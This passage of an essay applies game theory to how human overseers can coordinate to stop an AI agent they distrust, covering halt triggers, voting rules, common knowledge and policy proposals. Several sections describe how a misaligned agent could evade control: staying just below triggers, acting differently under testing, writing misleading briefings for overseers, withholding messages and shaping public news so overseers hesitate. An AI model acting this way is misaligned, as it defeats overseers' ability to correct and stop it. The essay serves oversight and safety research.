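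Suppose, as a simplified example, that a plot succeeds only if the plotter is strong and the vizier helps, and that the vizier gains 10 from a successful betrayal and loses 10 from a failed one. If one plotter in ten is strong, a vizier who cannot tell which plotters are strong expects to lose 8 by joining, so he stays loyal. An able vizier can tell, so he turns down the nine weak plotters and joins the strong one. If the ruler is weaker, so that four plotters in ten are strong, the first vizier still expects to lose 2 and stays loyal, while the able one betrays the ruler four times in ten. A secure ruler may accept the small risk of an able vizier in return for good service, but a weak ruler has more reason to hire a mediocre one.

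The political scientist Scott Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, previews a newer model he is developing with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja. They drop the outside enemy and instead let the vizier try to take the ruler's place. They also ask whether the ruler would hire a vizier at all, and they let a successful usurper face the same problem with his own vizier.

Gehlbach names the resulting patterns after historical figures. Idi Amin, who ruled Uganda for eight years, had no regular second-in-command. A ruler does without one if he is so incompetent that he would probably lose a contest for power, because buying a deputy's loyalty would then cost more than the deputy's help is worth. Rulers also tend to do without one when holding power is very lucrative and therefore tempting. Stalin had Vyacheslav Molotov, who was competent enough to be useful but no match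 for a man like Trotsky. Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, was so able that he could rely on the gifted İsmet İnönü. Gehlbach regards partnerships like theirs as exceptional.

This newer model fits an AI system better than the older one, because overseers mostly fear what the agent might do for its own ends. On this model, overseers should look at the gap between the agent's abilities and their own. When the safety team in *AI 2027* asked OpenBrain to go back to Agent-3, it was asking for a less able but safer agent, like Molotov. Overseers could also try to become more like Atatürk, for example by training their staff and building better monitoring tools, which would make an abler agent safer to employ. Agent-4 is in the position of the usurper who needs a vizier, because it has to make sure that Agent-5 will serve it.

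The comparison is limited because Gehlbach's examples of rulers illustrate a theory but do not test it, and because overseers can retrain an AI system and look inside it, which no sultan could do with his vizier. But a ruler who settled for a mediocre minister could expect him to stay mediocre, whereas a company may install a more capable model every few months. At each upgrade, the company would have to decide again whether to settle for a less capable model, usually while a competitor was offering its customers something better.

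### What a trigger has to settle

Overseers who have chosen their agent also need to decide what would make them stop it. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a study of emergencies in which people fail to keep an AI system under control. The study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should set off an emergency response. AI companies' published safety frameworks did not share a consistent approach to escalation, and governments and developers did not agree on which capabilities were dangerous or which warning signs mattered most.

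A usable trigger leaves overseers little to debate when they need to act. A company might write that if the agent contacts any computer outside an approved list, the security officer on duty cuts its network access within 15 minutes, and only a vote by three of the five directors can restore it. This rule specifies an observable event, a person who must respond, an action, a deadline and a way to restore access. A promise to "pause the system if it becomes dangerous" lacks most of these, and the overseers would first have to debate whether the system was dangerous.

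The rule also addresses both difficulties that keep willing people from acting together. The officer doesn't need to guess what the directors think, because she can act without them, and she can't leave the job to somebody else, because it is assigned to her. Bringing the system back now takes three directors' votes, whereas without the trigger, stopping it would have taken three.

A capable agent may learn where the threshold is and stay just below it. Somani and colleagues point out that models may behave differently in tests than in use, so a trigger that depends on test results could miss the systems it was meant for. Overseers can reduce this problem by using several signals, some of which the agent cannot see. They can also use a trigger that depends on no evidence, such as letting the agent's access expire every three months unless they renew it, though renewal could become a formality.

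Overseers may also waive their own trigger for halting the agent. If a halt would stop a bank from making payments, the directors will call the security officer to ask her not to go ahead, well before her 15 minutes are up. A trigger is therefore believable only if the organization can bear the consequences of a halt, which usually means keeping another way to do the work. Preparation is hard to separate from dependence partly because a company with a backup has a more believable trigger and also needs the agent less.

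Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write clear escalation procedures and practice them regularly. They also want containment measures that people can use quickly and adapt to circumstances, because such measures may fail once a system controls significant resources. They recommend protected channels through which employees can report problems. Such a channel might have let the worried researchers at OpenBrain raise their concerns without going to the *New York Times*.

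Practice is useful because a written plan can be wrong about who has to cooperate. A company may believe that one engineer can disconnect the agent, then discover in a drill that it takes nine people in three departments, not all of whom are available. RAND has also run a crisis exercise called "Robot Insurgency", in which participants play senior American officials who have to respond to AI-driven cyberattacks before they can be sure who or what is behind them. It would help officials in that position to know beforehand which steps make sense whatever the source of the attacks.

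### The number of people needed to stop a system

A trigger can't cover every danger, so overseers also need a rule for cases that call for judgment. Suppose five overseers each decide independently whether a system is dangerous. Each has a 60% chance of recognizing a real danger and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm about a safe system.

If any one of the five overseers can halt the system, the chance that a real danger gets through is the chance that all five miss it, which is 0.4⁵, or about 1 percent. They therefore catch about 99 percent of dangers. But all five avoid a false alarm only 59 percent of the time, so they also halt 41 percent of safe systems. The table gives the results for stricter rules. Its last column assumes that an overseer who recognizes a danger speaks up only half the time, perhaps for fear of the consequences.

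| Overseers needed | Entrenchment (θ) | Dangers caught | Safe cases halted | Dangers caught if overseers speak up half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.2 | 99% | 41% | 83% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.4 | 91% | 8% | 47% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 68% | 1% | 16% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 34% | under 0.1% | 3% |
| 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 8% | under 0.1% | under 1% |

Requiring two overseers instead of one to order a stop seems worthwhile, since it avoids most of the false alarms and misses only 8 percent more of the dangers. Requiring a simple majority misses almost a third of the dangers. If the rule requires unanimity, the overseers will hardly ever stop anything, however dangerous.

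The best rule depends on how common real dangers are and how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose the system is dangerous in one of every 20 cases the overseers consider. Requiring two votes for a halt is then better than requiring three if missing a danger is more than about 6 times as bad as a needless halt. Requiring one vote is better than requiring two only if missing a danger is more than about 81 times as bad. A ratio of 81 does not seem too high for a system that might escape for good, but it does for one that might embarrass the company.

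This calculation leaves out how people would react to needless halts. With the same one case in 20, about nine out of ten halts under the one-person rule would be false alarms, and after a few of them people would start looking for ways around the rule. The share of false alarms would be a little under two-thirds under the two-person rule and about a fifth under the three-person rule.

Overseers could avoid some of this trade-off by making the first step small. One overseer might be able to suspend the agent's most dangerous permissions for a day, two might extend the suspension for a week, and three might order a shutdown. The day's suspension gives the others time to look at the evidence while the agent can do less harm, and it is only a nuisance if the alarm is false.

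The threshold matters even more when people are timid, as the last column of the table shows. If overseers speak up only half the time, they still catch 83 percent of dangers under the one-person rule, but only 16 percent under the three-person rule. These figures overstate how well the stricter rules work, because overseers are probably more timid under them. An overseer who can stop the system alone runs no risk of a failed attempt, so the cost c hardly affects her decision, but it matters when she needs two others to join her. A drawback of the one-person rule is that each of the five may leave the decision to the other four. A rota that makes one named overseer responsible each week would help.

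### When everyone relies on the same reports

All these figures assume the overseers form their opinions separately. If they accept or reject the same briefing together, they catch 60 percent of dangers and halt 10 percent of safe cases, whether the rule requires one vote or five.

The situation is worse if the agent writes the briefing. Suppose a dangerous system can make itself look exactly like a safe one, so that each overseer's chance of raising the alarm falls to 0.1 in both cases. The overseers may still disagree, but their votes no longer depend on whether the system is dangerous. The one-person rule now halts the dangerous system 41 percent of the time and the three-person rule halts it 1 percent of the time, the same rates at which they halt a safe one.

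One overseer with her own source of information can make a large difference if the voting rule lets her act on it. Suppose she reads logs that the agent cannot alter and recognizes a danger with a probability of 0.6, as before, while the other four still depend on the agent. If one vote is enough, the overseers catch 74 percent of dangers instead of 41 percent. If three votes are needed, the figure rises only from 1 percent to 3 percent, because two people who have read that everything is fine would still have to vote with her.

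Independent information and a low threshold for action therefore give much more protection together than either does alone. An organization that hires an outside auditor, but can act on the findings only if a majority of its poorly informed directors agree, gets relatively little protection. The auditor might persuade the directors, but the agent will be trying to persuade them too.

### Stopping powers in the wrong hands

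A rule that makes an AI system easy to stop also gives somebody a power they could misuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how a small group could use AI to seize power. Coups have always depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse to take part, but a group with capable AI would need far fewer of them. Davidson and his coauthors are concerned about systems that obey whoever leads an organization, systems with secretly trained loyalties, and leaders who keep the most powerful systems to themselves.

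Their argument is mainly about people who control AI, so it helps correct plans that assume the overseers are always innocent. A faction on an oversight committee could halt the system that guards its opponents' networks and leave its own running. It could also declare an emergency and retrain the system to obey its members, which would look like restraint to everyone else. Even a single overseer could extort favors by threatening to switch off a system the organization cannot do without, and this threat becomes more effective as the organization grows more dependent.

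Because of these abuses, different actions should require different levels of agreement. Someone who can only halt a system can do harm only by stopping useful work, while someone who can retrain it can make it work for her. Overseers could therefore let one person halt the system but require a large majority, with outside witnesses, to retrain it or switch it back on. They could also apply every halt to all copies of the system, including those used by the person who orders it, and lift the halt after a day or so unless a second overseer confirms it.

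During an attempted coup, a day without the systems that protect a government may give the plotters all the time they need. Davidson and his coauthors want developers to build AI systems that refuse to help with coups, to check them for secret loyalties, and to give several parties access to the most capable ones. Refusal is the delicate part, because a system that refuses orders from a faction must first decide who counts as one. A misaligned system could call any overseers who tried to restrain it a faction, much as Agent-4 does in its letters to foreign leaders.

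One solution is to let the system refuse to act for a suspected faction but never resist being switched off. If it is wrong about the faction, people lose some work, and if it is right, the plotters are left with an idle machine, which is much less useful to them than an obedient one. This does not help when the plotters want to disable the system, so a government would still need people and older equipment that could protect it for a while.

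### The White House accord

In late September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main terms. Each company agreed to four layers of protection:

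- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks them as well;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems they find.

The White House and the companies set dates on December 3, after a series of incidents that autumn had made the subject urgent. According to CNA (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place by December 31. They also agreed to set minimum internal standards for the controls by January 31, 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance by the same day, a softer promise than the others. The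 auditors are due a month before the standards, which could be useful if the companies let them help write the standards.

The reporting line is probably the most valuable part of preparation for overseers who may one day distrust a system. If a board committee hears separately from its own staff and from an outside auditor, its members are less likely to all be misled at once. The committee also gives directors a regular time to meet.

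The four layers include no trigger for a halt. The committee must see that problems are fixed, but the quoted terms don't specify which findings require a halt, how soon it must follow or how many directors must vote for it. The auditor can report a danger, but the accord gives her no power to act on it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor appointed by the government and no single method of testing. Six companies could therefore hire six auditors who use six different tests, so a director would have little to compare her company's result with when judging whether it was alarming.

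The companies could still fill some of these gaps in January by writing triggers and voting rules into their minimum standards, though they would be free to remove these provisions later.

### The proposals of November 30

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supports the accord but thinks that voluntary promises are not enough. He has argued that the public is in danger if even one company breaks its commitments, as the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and a pace of development that safety work can match. He considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he writes that the risk of losing control of AI depends partly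 on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

The testing and pacing rules come closest to supplying what the accord lacks. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and government bodies or licensed outsiders would test it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) explains that a regulator could forbid the release of a model that proved too dangerous, and that an agency would set the capability thresholds above which a company could not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. These rules set a condition and a consequence, and give someone outside the company the authority to impose that consequence. An outside regulator also depends less on the model than the company's directors do, at least until the regulator starts using the model for its own work.

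Amodei's proposed speed limit would apply without any evidence of misbehavior. A company that had trained a considerably more capable model would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and the agency could extend the wait. The rule would apply equally to a model that hid its aims perfectly, and it would delay the step that mattered most in *AI 2027*, where Agent-4 designed its own successor. Anthropic plans to try a shorter version, waiting 14 days after training an advanced model before using it this way. UA.News notes that the company would still allow work on safety and security during those days, so a misaligned model might be helping with the safeguards meant for the next one.

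Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training for its next major model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei says that no incident caused the delay and that he will extend it if progress is unsatisfactory. The delay shows that a company can hold back before anything has gone wrong, but not that it would restrain a system it already relied on. Anthropic also sets the standard itself and judges whether it has met it.

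Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports many of these proposals but doubts they have enough force. He asks who would audit the risk assessments and decide whether they were good enough. He believes a determined company could satisfy the letter of the rules, and notes that Anthropic already wrote one safety framework for a Californian law alongside its own separate policy. He is also disappointed that companies have let in embedded evaluators, outsiders who were supposed to have the same access as employees, but, partly to protect trade secrets, have not given them the full access they promised. If he is right, these evaluators are a less independent source of information than they were meant to be, because the company still chooses part of what they see.

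Other critics want a prohibition. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. In Gehlbach's model, this corresponds to a ruler who would rather have no vizier than one who could overthrow him.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's. It concerns the choice of agent more than the power to stop one. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, argue for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) summarizes their reasoning, which is that even a fully aligned system could slip out of human control if it far exceeded what people can understand.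 Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before their models crossed each threshold, starting with proof that people could monitor them. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, which is close to a Molotov rule that gradually becomes an Atatürk rule.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability with *perplexity* and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations, so a lower number is better. The measure is appealing because it is a single number that changes steadily as models improve. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories cannot easily compare their figures and that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step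 reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

These are serious weaknesses in a trigger, because a model could become much more capable through better reasoning without reaching the threshold, and a company that wanted to continue would be taking its own measurements. The proposal also does not settle who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play. A shared standard could still make it easier for a company to stop at a threshold, since it would have some assurance that its competitors had to stop there too.

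Both proposals mainly address the period before deployment. The overseers of a system that has run a company's security for a year need a rule for withdrawing it, and they have more to lose by using that rule than a developer does by delaying a launch. Amodei's thresholds could cover such systems if the law let the agency order a model out of service as well as block its deployment.

Congress may take some time to decide. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that American AI legislation has largely stalled. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but the White House may well oppose a bill. A board can adopt a trigger, a voting rule and a yearly drill without waiting for a law, but it can also repeal them at its next meeting, perhaps on the advice of the AI system they were meant to restrain.

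## How people who share a distrust find out that they share it

Without a trigger, overseers need some confidence in each other before they act against an agent they distrust. Suppose two overseers must both act to restrain it. If they act together, each gains 3. An overseer who acts alone loses 2, perhaps because the agent's admirers force her off the committee. One who waits neither gains nor loses.

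If she puts the chance that her colleague will act at p, acting brings her 3p − 2(1 − p) on average, or 5p − 2. Acting is therefore at least as good as waiting if she thinks her colleague is at least 40 percent likely to act. The colleague reasons the same way about her, so both may act or both may wait, as in any coordination problem.

In a larger coalition, each member needs more confidence in the others. Suppose five overseers must all act, with the same gains and losses as before. Each still needs at least a 40 percent chance of success, but now depends on four other people. If they decide independently and she trusts each of them equally, p⁴ has to be at least 0.4, which makes p about 0.8. Someone who is 70 percent sure of each colleague would act with any one of them, but the chance that all four join her is only 24 percent.

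A plan requires much less trust if it can succeed with one person missing. If any three of the four others are enough, she needs to be only 56 percent confident in each. Approaching colleagues as a group also helps. After four separate conversations, she might be 75 percent sure of each person and therefore only 32 percent sure that all four will act. If the four have agreed to act or wait together, she needs to be only 40 percent sure that the group will act.

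### Hidden opinions and sudden cascades

Overseers who distrust an AI system have a reason to hide their distrust as long as they think they are in the minority. They praise the system in meetings, and each takes the others' praise as a sign that no one else distrusts it. The economist Timur Kuran studied how people under dictatorships conceal their opinions in this way, and he used this concealment to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone.

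In a hypothetical group of ten overseers, each will criticize the agent openly once enough others have. The first will speak alone, the second needs one earlier critic, the third needs two, and so on up to the most cautious, who needs nine. The first overseer speaks, which prompts the second, then the third, until all ten have spoken. If the second overseer instead needs two earlier critics, the first still speaks, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two.

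These two committees distrust the agent almost equally, and an observer could not have told them apart beforehand. Overseers' silence is therefore poor evidence that they trust a system. The agent could also prevent the whole cascade by reassuring one person, if it could identify that person. A system that drafts the overseers' letters and summarizes their meetings might do so more easily than they could.

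Cascades can also make distrust seem better founded than it is. Overseers who speak late are partly following those who spoke earlier, so ten critics may have no more evidence between them than the first one had. Colleagues who want to know what the others think would do better to ask everyone separately, before anybody has spoken, and reveal the answers together.

### Why private agreement is not enough

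Suppose an auditor asks five overseers in confidence whether they distrust the agent, and all five say they do. If she tells each of them the result privately, every overseer knows that the others share the distrust, but not that the others have been told. A colleague who has not been told will probably wait to act, and even one who has may wait in case somebody else has not.

The overseers lack *common knowledge*, which means that everyone knows a thing, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The auditor could have created it by reading the result aloud to all five together. The political scientist Michael Chwe argues that public ceremonies create common knowledge in a similar way, because each person in the crowd sees both the ceremony and the others watching it.

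A few rounds of confirmation can fall well short of a meeting, as Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game*. In his example, only one of two players learns which situation they are in. After any finite number of steps of the form "I know that you know", their position is still very different from common knowledge.

If the loss from acting alone rises from 2 to 4 in the example of the two overseers, each needs to be 4/7, or 57 percent, confident that the other will act. Only the committee's chair can find out whether the agent is dangerous. If it is, her computer sends a message to the head of security, his computer automatically confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 percent chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. If the agent is safe, no message is sent, and anyone who acts against it loses by doing so.

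The head of security will wait if he has heard nothing, because the agent is then probably safe. Suppose the chair has sent her message and received no confirmation. Either her message was lost, or it arrived and the confirmation was lost. The first is slightly more likely (50.25 percent against 49.75), because the confirmation could be lost only if her message had arrived. So she is less than 50 percent sure that he has heard anything, and she waits.

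The head of security can work this out. If he has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more, he faces the same odds. His confirmation was probably lost, in which case the chair is waiting, so he waits too. The same argument applies to every later message, so neither of them acts even after fifty confirmations.

Rubinstein calls the example paradoxical, and most people would surely act long before the fiftieth confirmation. The argument holds only if both people can follow it to the end and expect each other to do so.

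The chain of doubt also depends on a large enough loss from acting alone. With the original loss of 2, the chair needs only 40 percent confidence to act, so 49.75 percent is enough. She can act when she discovers the danger and he can act when he hears from her, so the chain never begins. Both waiting is still a stable outcome, but no longer the only one. Reducing the loss therefore helps these two more than any number of extra messages would.

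They could also agree not to send confirmations. The chair would then be 99 percent sure that her single message had arrived, and she would have no missing reply to worry about. An intermediary has a similar effect. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players, who can then coordinate as long as messages rarely fail. If the auditor wrote to the chair and the head of security and asked for no reply, each would know how likely the other's letter was to arrive. Even with a loss of 4, they could act together if up to 40 percent of letters failed.

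Small private meetings may be less useful than they seem. *Faulty Communication*, a paper on variations of the game, finds that coordination can also be impossible among more than two players who meet publicly but never all together. Overseers who meet in twos and threes may each be unsure what happened in the other meetings.

### Coordination without perfect common knowledge

Strictly speaking, people almost never acquire new common knowledge. On the usual definition, everyone has to learn at the same instant that a fact has become common knowledge. If a message takes either one or two seconds to arrive and the recipient doesn't know when it was sent, that instant may never come. Gonczarowski and Moses (2024) point out in *Common Knowledge, Regained* that, on this definition, small delays in the connection would keep any new idea from an online meeting from being common knowledge when the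 meeting ended. They add that two people who looked each other in the eye and shook hands on a deal would not have common knowledge of it.

One proposed definition of common knowledge refers to events instead of a shared moment. When the sender sends a note, she knows that when the recipient receives it, he will know that she knew its content when she sent it, and so on. For example, suppose a carrier pigeon takes seven to eight hours to deliver the note. If pigeons always arrive safely, the two people have common knowledge in this sense and can act on it, although they acquire it hours apart.

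Gonczarowski and Moses prove that sending the note creates such common knowledge only if the note is certain to arrive, though its arrival time can be uncertain. Rubinstein's players therefore lack common knowledge under both the old definition and the new one.

In one example, two generals want to attack a city together at sundown, and each needs at least an hour to prepare. Around noon, one general learns that conditions are favorable and sends the other an emissary, who is certain to arrive in one to two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock. They can still coordinate, because the first can start preparing at once and the second can start when the emissary arrives.

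Other cases take more than one message. In another of their games, nobody knows beforehand how long the messengers will take, so the sender attacks only if a reply reaches her before her own deadline. Gonczarowski and Moses show that, when a failed attack is an infinite loss, the generals can do no better than to attack as soon as they have common knowledge of the new kind. Overseers face finite losses, so they can act without being certain. A similar result holds in that case, with each player sufficiently confident about what the other believes.

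Overseers need a notice to reach everyone before anyone has to act. A courier may manage this despite being slow, but if the agent runs the network, it could withhold one copy of an instant message. Even if it withholds nothing, that possibility gives each recipient a reason to doubt that the others received the notice.

### When nobody knows how many people it takes

So far we have assumed that the overseers know how large a coalition they need. In practice they would have to estimate entrenchment, θ, and their estimates would differ. Economists study such situations with *global games*, in which each player has slightly different information about the same facts. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) applies the theory to bank runs, currency crises and debt. The version in *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) fits overseers well, because its players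 must decide whether to attack a regime of unknown strength.

Translated to overseers, the basic game has four rules:

- Restraint succeeds if the share of overseers who act is at least θ.
- An overseer who acts gains 1 − c if restraint succeeds and loses c if it fails.
- An overseer who waits gets 0 in either case.
- Each has a private estimate of θ, which equals the true value plus a random error.

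Here c is the loss from a failed attempt as a fraction of the total benefit. In the example with two overseers, the total benefit was 5, so the gain of 3 becomes 0.6 and the loss of 2 becomes 0.4, which is c. As before, an overseer acts if she thinks the chance of success is at least c. In this game, the group is so large that no single person noticeably changes the share.

If everyone knew θ, and it lay between 0 and 1, either everyone or no one might act. The private estimates remove this ambiguity. Suppose each overseer acts if her estimate is no higher than a cutoff x*. The errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and Φ(k) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below k. When true entrenchment is θ, the share of overseers whose estimates are below the cutoff is:

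share acting = Φ((x* − θ)/σ)

This share falls as θ rises, so at one critical value, θ*, it is just large enough for restraint to succeed:

θ* = Φ((x* − θ*)/σ)

Restraint succeeds whenever θ is at or below θ*. It remains to find out where θ* lies. An overseer whose estimate is exactly x* must be indifferent between acting and waiting, so for her the chance of success is exactly c. With a *flat prior*, meaning that overseers considered every value of θ equally likely before they formed their estimates, she believes that the true θ is normally distributed around x* with standard deviation σ. Her chance of success is therefore:

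Φ((θ* − x*)/σ) = c

The quantity inside Φ is the same as in the equation for θ*, with the sign reversed. Since Φ(−k) = 1 − Φ(k), the left side equals 1 − θ*. So 1 − θ* = c, and:

θ* = 1 − c

With c = 0.4, attempts succeed only up to θ = 0.6, although united action would succeed up to θ = 1. In the table, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, and overseers act on estimates of θ up to about 0.625.

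| True entrenchment (θ) | Share who act | Result | Result if everyone acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89% | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 0.6 | 60% | Just succeeds | Succeeds |
| 0.7 | 23% | Fails | Succeeds |
| 0.8 | 4% | Fails | Succeeds |

At θ = 0.7, nearly a quarter of the overseers act and suffer for it, though all of them would have gained if the rest had joined. More accurate private estimates would not have made the action succeed, because θ* does not depend on σ. Participation would only have fallen more steeply around 0.6, with nearly everyone acting just below it and hardly anyone just above.

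Morris and Shin explain the result more simply. The overseer at the cutoff has no idea whether her estimate is higher or lower than most people's, so she considers every level of support, from nobody to everybody, equally likely. If restraint takes 60 percent of the overseers, the chance that enough will act is 40 percent, which is exactly what she needs. When estimates are accurate, a player can reach the right decision without thinking through endless layers of belief, by estimating θ, assuming every level of support is equally likely and choosing the better action.

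The same shortcut gives a rough answer for a small committee. With five overseers, the number of supporters among the other four can be anything from zero to four, and each number has a 20 percent chance. If restraint takes three people, an overseer needs support from at least two of the others. The chance of that is 60 percent, so she acts. If restraint takes all five, the chance is only 20 percent, so she waits.

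The flat prior is a strong assumption, since overseers who work together will usually share some idea of how entrenched the agent is. Angeletos and colleagues show that the game is certain to have a single outcome only if private estimates are accurate enough relative to this shared idea. For example, if the shared idea has a standard deviation of 0.2, private errors must have a standard deviation of about 0.1 or less. Otherwise the game may again have several outcomes, depending on what people expect. Their paper also allows repeated attempts, so overseers must also decide when to act.

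### Who benefits from success

The game assumes that only those who join benefit from success. This assumption fits overseers, who can benefit from restraining the system without joining the effort, less well than it fits speculators, who profit from a currency's fall only if they have bet against it.

Suppose that overseers who wait also gain the full benefit of 1 when restraint succeeds. In a very large group, one overseer's choice does not affect the result, so joining only lowers her payoff by c. Nobody joins, even if restraint requires only a small share of the group.

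In a small committee she might make the difference, but perhaps not often enough for her to act. If restraint takes three of five overseers, her joining matters only when exactly two of the other four act. If the four decide independently, with equal probability, the chance of this is at most 37.5 percent, whatever that probability is. With c = 0.4 she needs a chance of at least 40 percent, so she waits however much she trusts them. If all five must act, nobody can free ride, but she again has to be 80 percent confident that each colleague will act. The committee could also name three members to act, each of whom would know that the attempt would fail without her.

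In reality, overseers who join would probably gain something extra, such as a say in what replaces the agent. If those who wait receive a fraction s of the benefit, the same derivation gives θ* = 1 − c/(1 − s). With c = 0.4, the cutoff falls from 0.6 to 0.47 if they receive a quarter of the benefit, and to 0.2 if they receive half. At 60 percent it reaches zero, and even the least entrenched agent is safe from removal. A cutoff of 0.6 is therefore optimistic when most of the benefit goes to everyone, whether or not they join.

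Free riding also makes it harder to talk honestly. Morris and Shin consider two players who can tell each other what they have observed before they decide whether to act. If each benefits from the other's action only when she also acts, they can tell the truth and coordinate as well as possible. But if each benefits whether or not she acts, each wants to encourage the other even when she plans to do nothing. An overseer who hears "I am as worried as you are, and you should raise it" may reasonably wonder whether her colleague also plans to act or only wants her to.

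### Making a failed attempt cheaper

Protecting overseers who try to halt the system and fail seems to be the most direct remedy, because it lowers c in the formula θ* = 1 − c. If c falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the cutoff θ* rises from 0.6 to 0.9. A company could rule that nobody may lose her job or access for proposing a halt, or it could put the question on the agenda every month so that raising it would not look like a revolt.

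Protecting people who stay out has the opposite effect. In Morris and Shin's debt example, lenders decide whether to renew their loans to a project that will collapse if too many refuse. A lender who refuses keeps her collateral. More valuable collateral reduces each lender's loss in a collapse, but it also makes her more willing to refuse, so the project collapses more often. In one of their calculations, adding a little collateral lowers the value of the debt when the collateral is worth almost nothing. An overseer who can resign quietly on generous terms is like a lender with valuable collateral, because she has more to give up by joining a coalition.

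Overseers could use sealed pledges to make a failed attempt almost harmless to themselves. Each would tell an outside lawyer how many colleagues would have to join before she acted. The lawyer would announce the names only if there were enough pledges to satisfy everyone on the list, and would otherwise destroy it. This would have allowed the silent committee of ten to act, since even its most cautious member would join if the other nine did. The announcement would also create common knowledge. But the scheme depends on a discreet lawyer, and it does not prevent free riding. Without the lawyer, overseers have to sound each other out in secret, as Lavrenti Beria's colleagues did in Moscow in 1953, and any of them may reveal the plan.

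### Public evidence and who supplies it

Public evidence can help a coalition far more than private evidence of the same quality. Morris and Shin note that financial markets seem to overreact when central bankers announce something everybody already knew. The reaction may be rational, because each trader learns from the announcement what the other traders have just heard.

The game of Angeletos and colleagues can quantify this. Suppose c is 0.4, the overseers' private estimates of θ have a standard error of 0.1, and an auditor publishes an estimate with a standard error of 0.3. If she reports that restraint takes 80 percent of the overseers, attempts succeed only when θ is at most 0.45. If she reports 40 percent, they succeed when θ is at most 0.74. The difference between the two reports changes each overseer's own estimate of θ by only 0.04, but it moves the cutoff by 0.29 because everyone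 knows that everyone has read the report. If each overseer had instead received separate private advice of the same quality, the cutoff would have stayed at 0.6.

Public evidence that the agent is dangerous also helps, by raising the benefit of success. If that benefit doubles and the loss from a failed attempt stays the same, c falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the cutoff rises to 0.8. But if only one overseer has the evidence, she still has to worry that her colleagues see less reason to act.

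An agent can use the same effect to protect itself, since a public reputation for being hard to remove makes people less willing to try. *Informational Puts* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui, 2023) shows how a party that controls public news can keep depositors from withdrawing their money from a bank, or citizens from joining a protest. The party stays silent while people do as it wishes. If too many stop, it releases inconclusive news that will very probably make the rest a little more confident, but has a small chance of making them much less confident. It can repeat this as often as necessary. Since everyone expects confidence to return, nobody has a reason to stop, and the party may never have to release any news.

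A party that controls public news can discourage a coalition even when the news is true and people interpret it correctly. An AI system that prepared the overseers' reports might therefore do this without lying, by choosing what to investigate and when to report it. The method fails if overseers want to act regardless of what the others do. It also relies on the party's control over public news, so an auditor who published on her own schedule could disrupt it.

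### A channel the agent does not run

Sharing evidence publicly is awkward if the agent can see it too. Overseers want all their colleagues to hear the auditor's report, and to know that the others have heard it, before the agent can prepare. The fictional committee in *AI 2027* would have found this difficult on OpenBrain's own network, because Agent-4 guarded it.

A channel that excludes the agent can be simple. The overseers could meet in a room without computers, hear the auditor in person and vote on paper. Everyone would see who was there, nobody would depend on a message arriving, and the agent could not read the discussion or write the summary. Members who joined by video would bring the problem back, especially if the agent managed the connection.

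Calling the first meeting where the agent cannot listen is the harder part, because the invitation is itself an accusation, and whoever sends it takes on much of the risk of acting alone. If the overseers already meet this way every month, no one needs to send such an invitation.

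## What is gained and lost by waiting

Overseers who know they all distrust an AI agent still have to choose when to act. If they wait, an auditor may find better evidence and hesitant colleagues may decide to join them. But the agent may also take on more work and win more allies, so a coalition large enough to restrain it now may be too small later.

### A ruler who outgrows his allies

Dictators' allies face a similar choice. Svolik (2009), in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, modeled a dictator who governs together with a ruling coalition. The argument has four steps:

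1. The dictator can use his position to gain power at his allies' expense.
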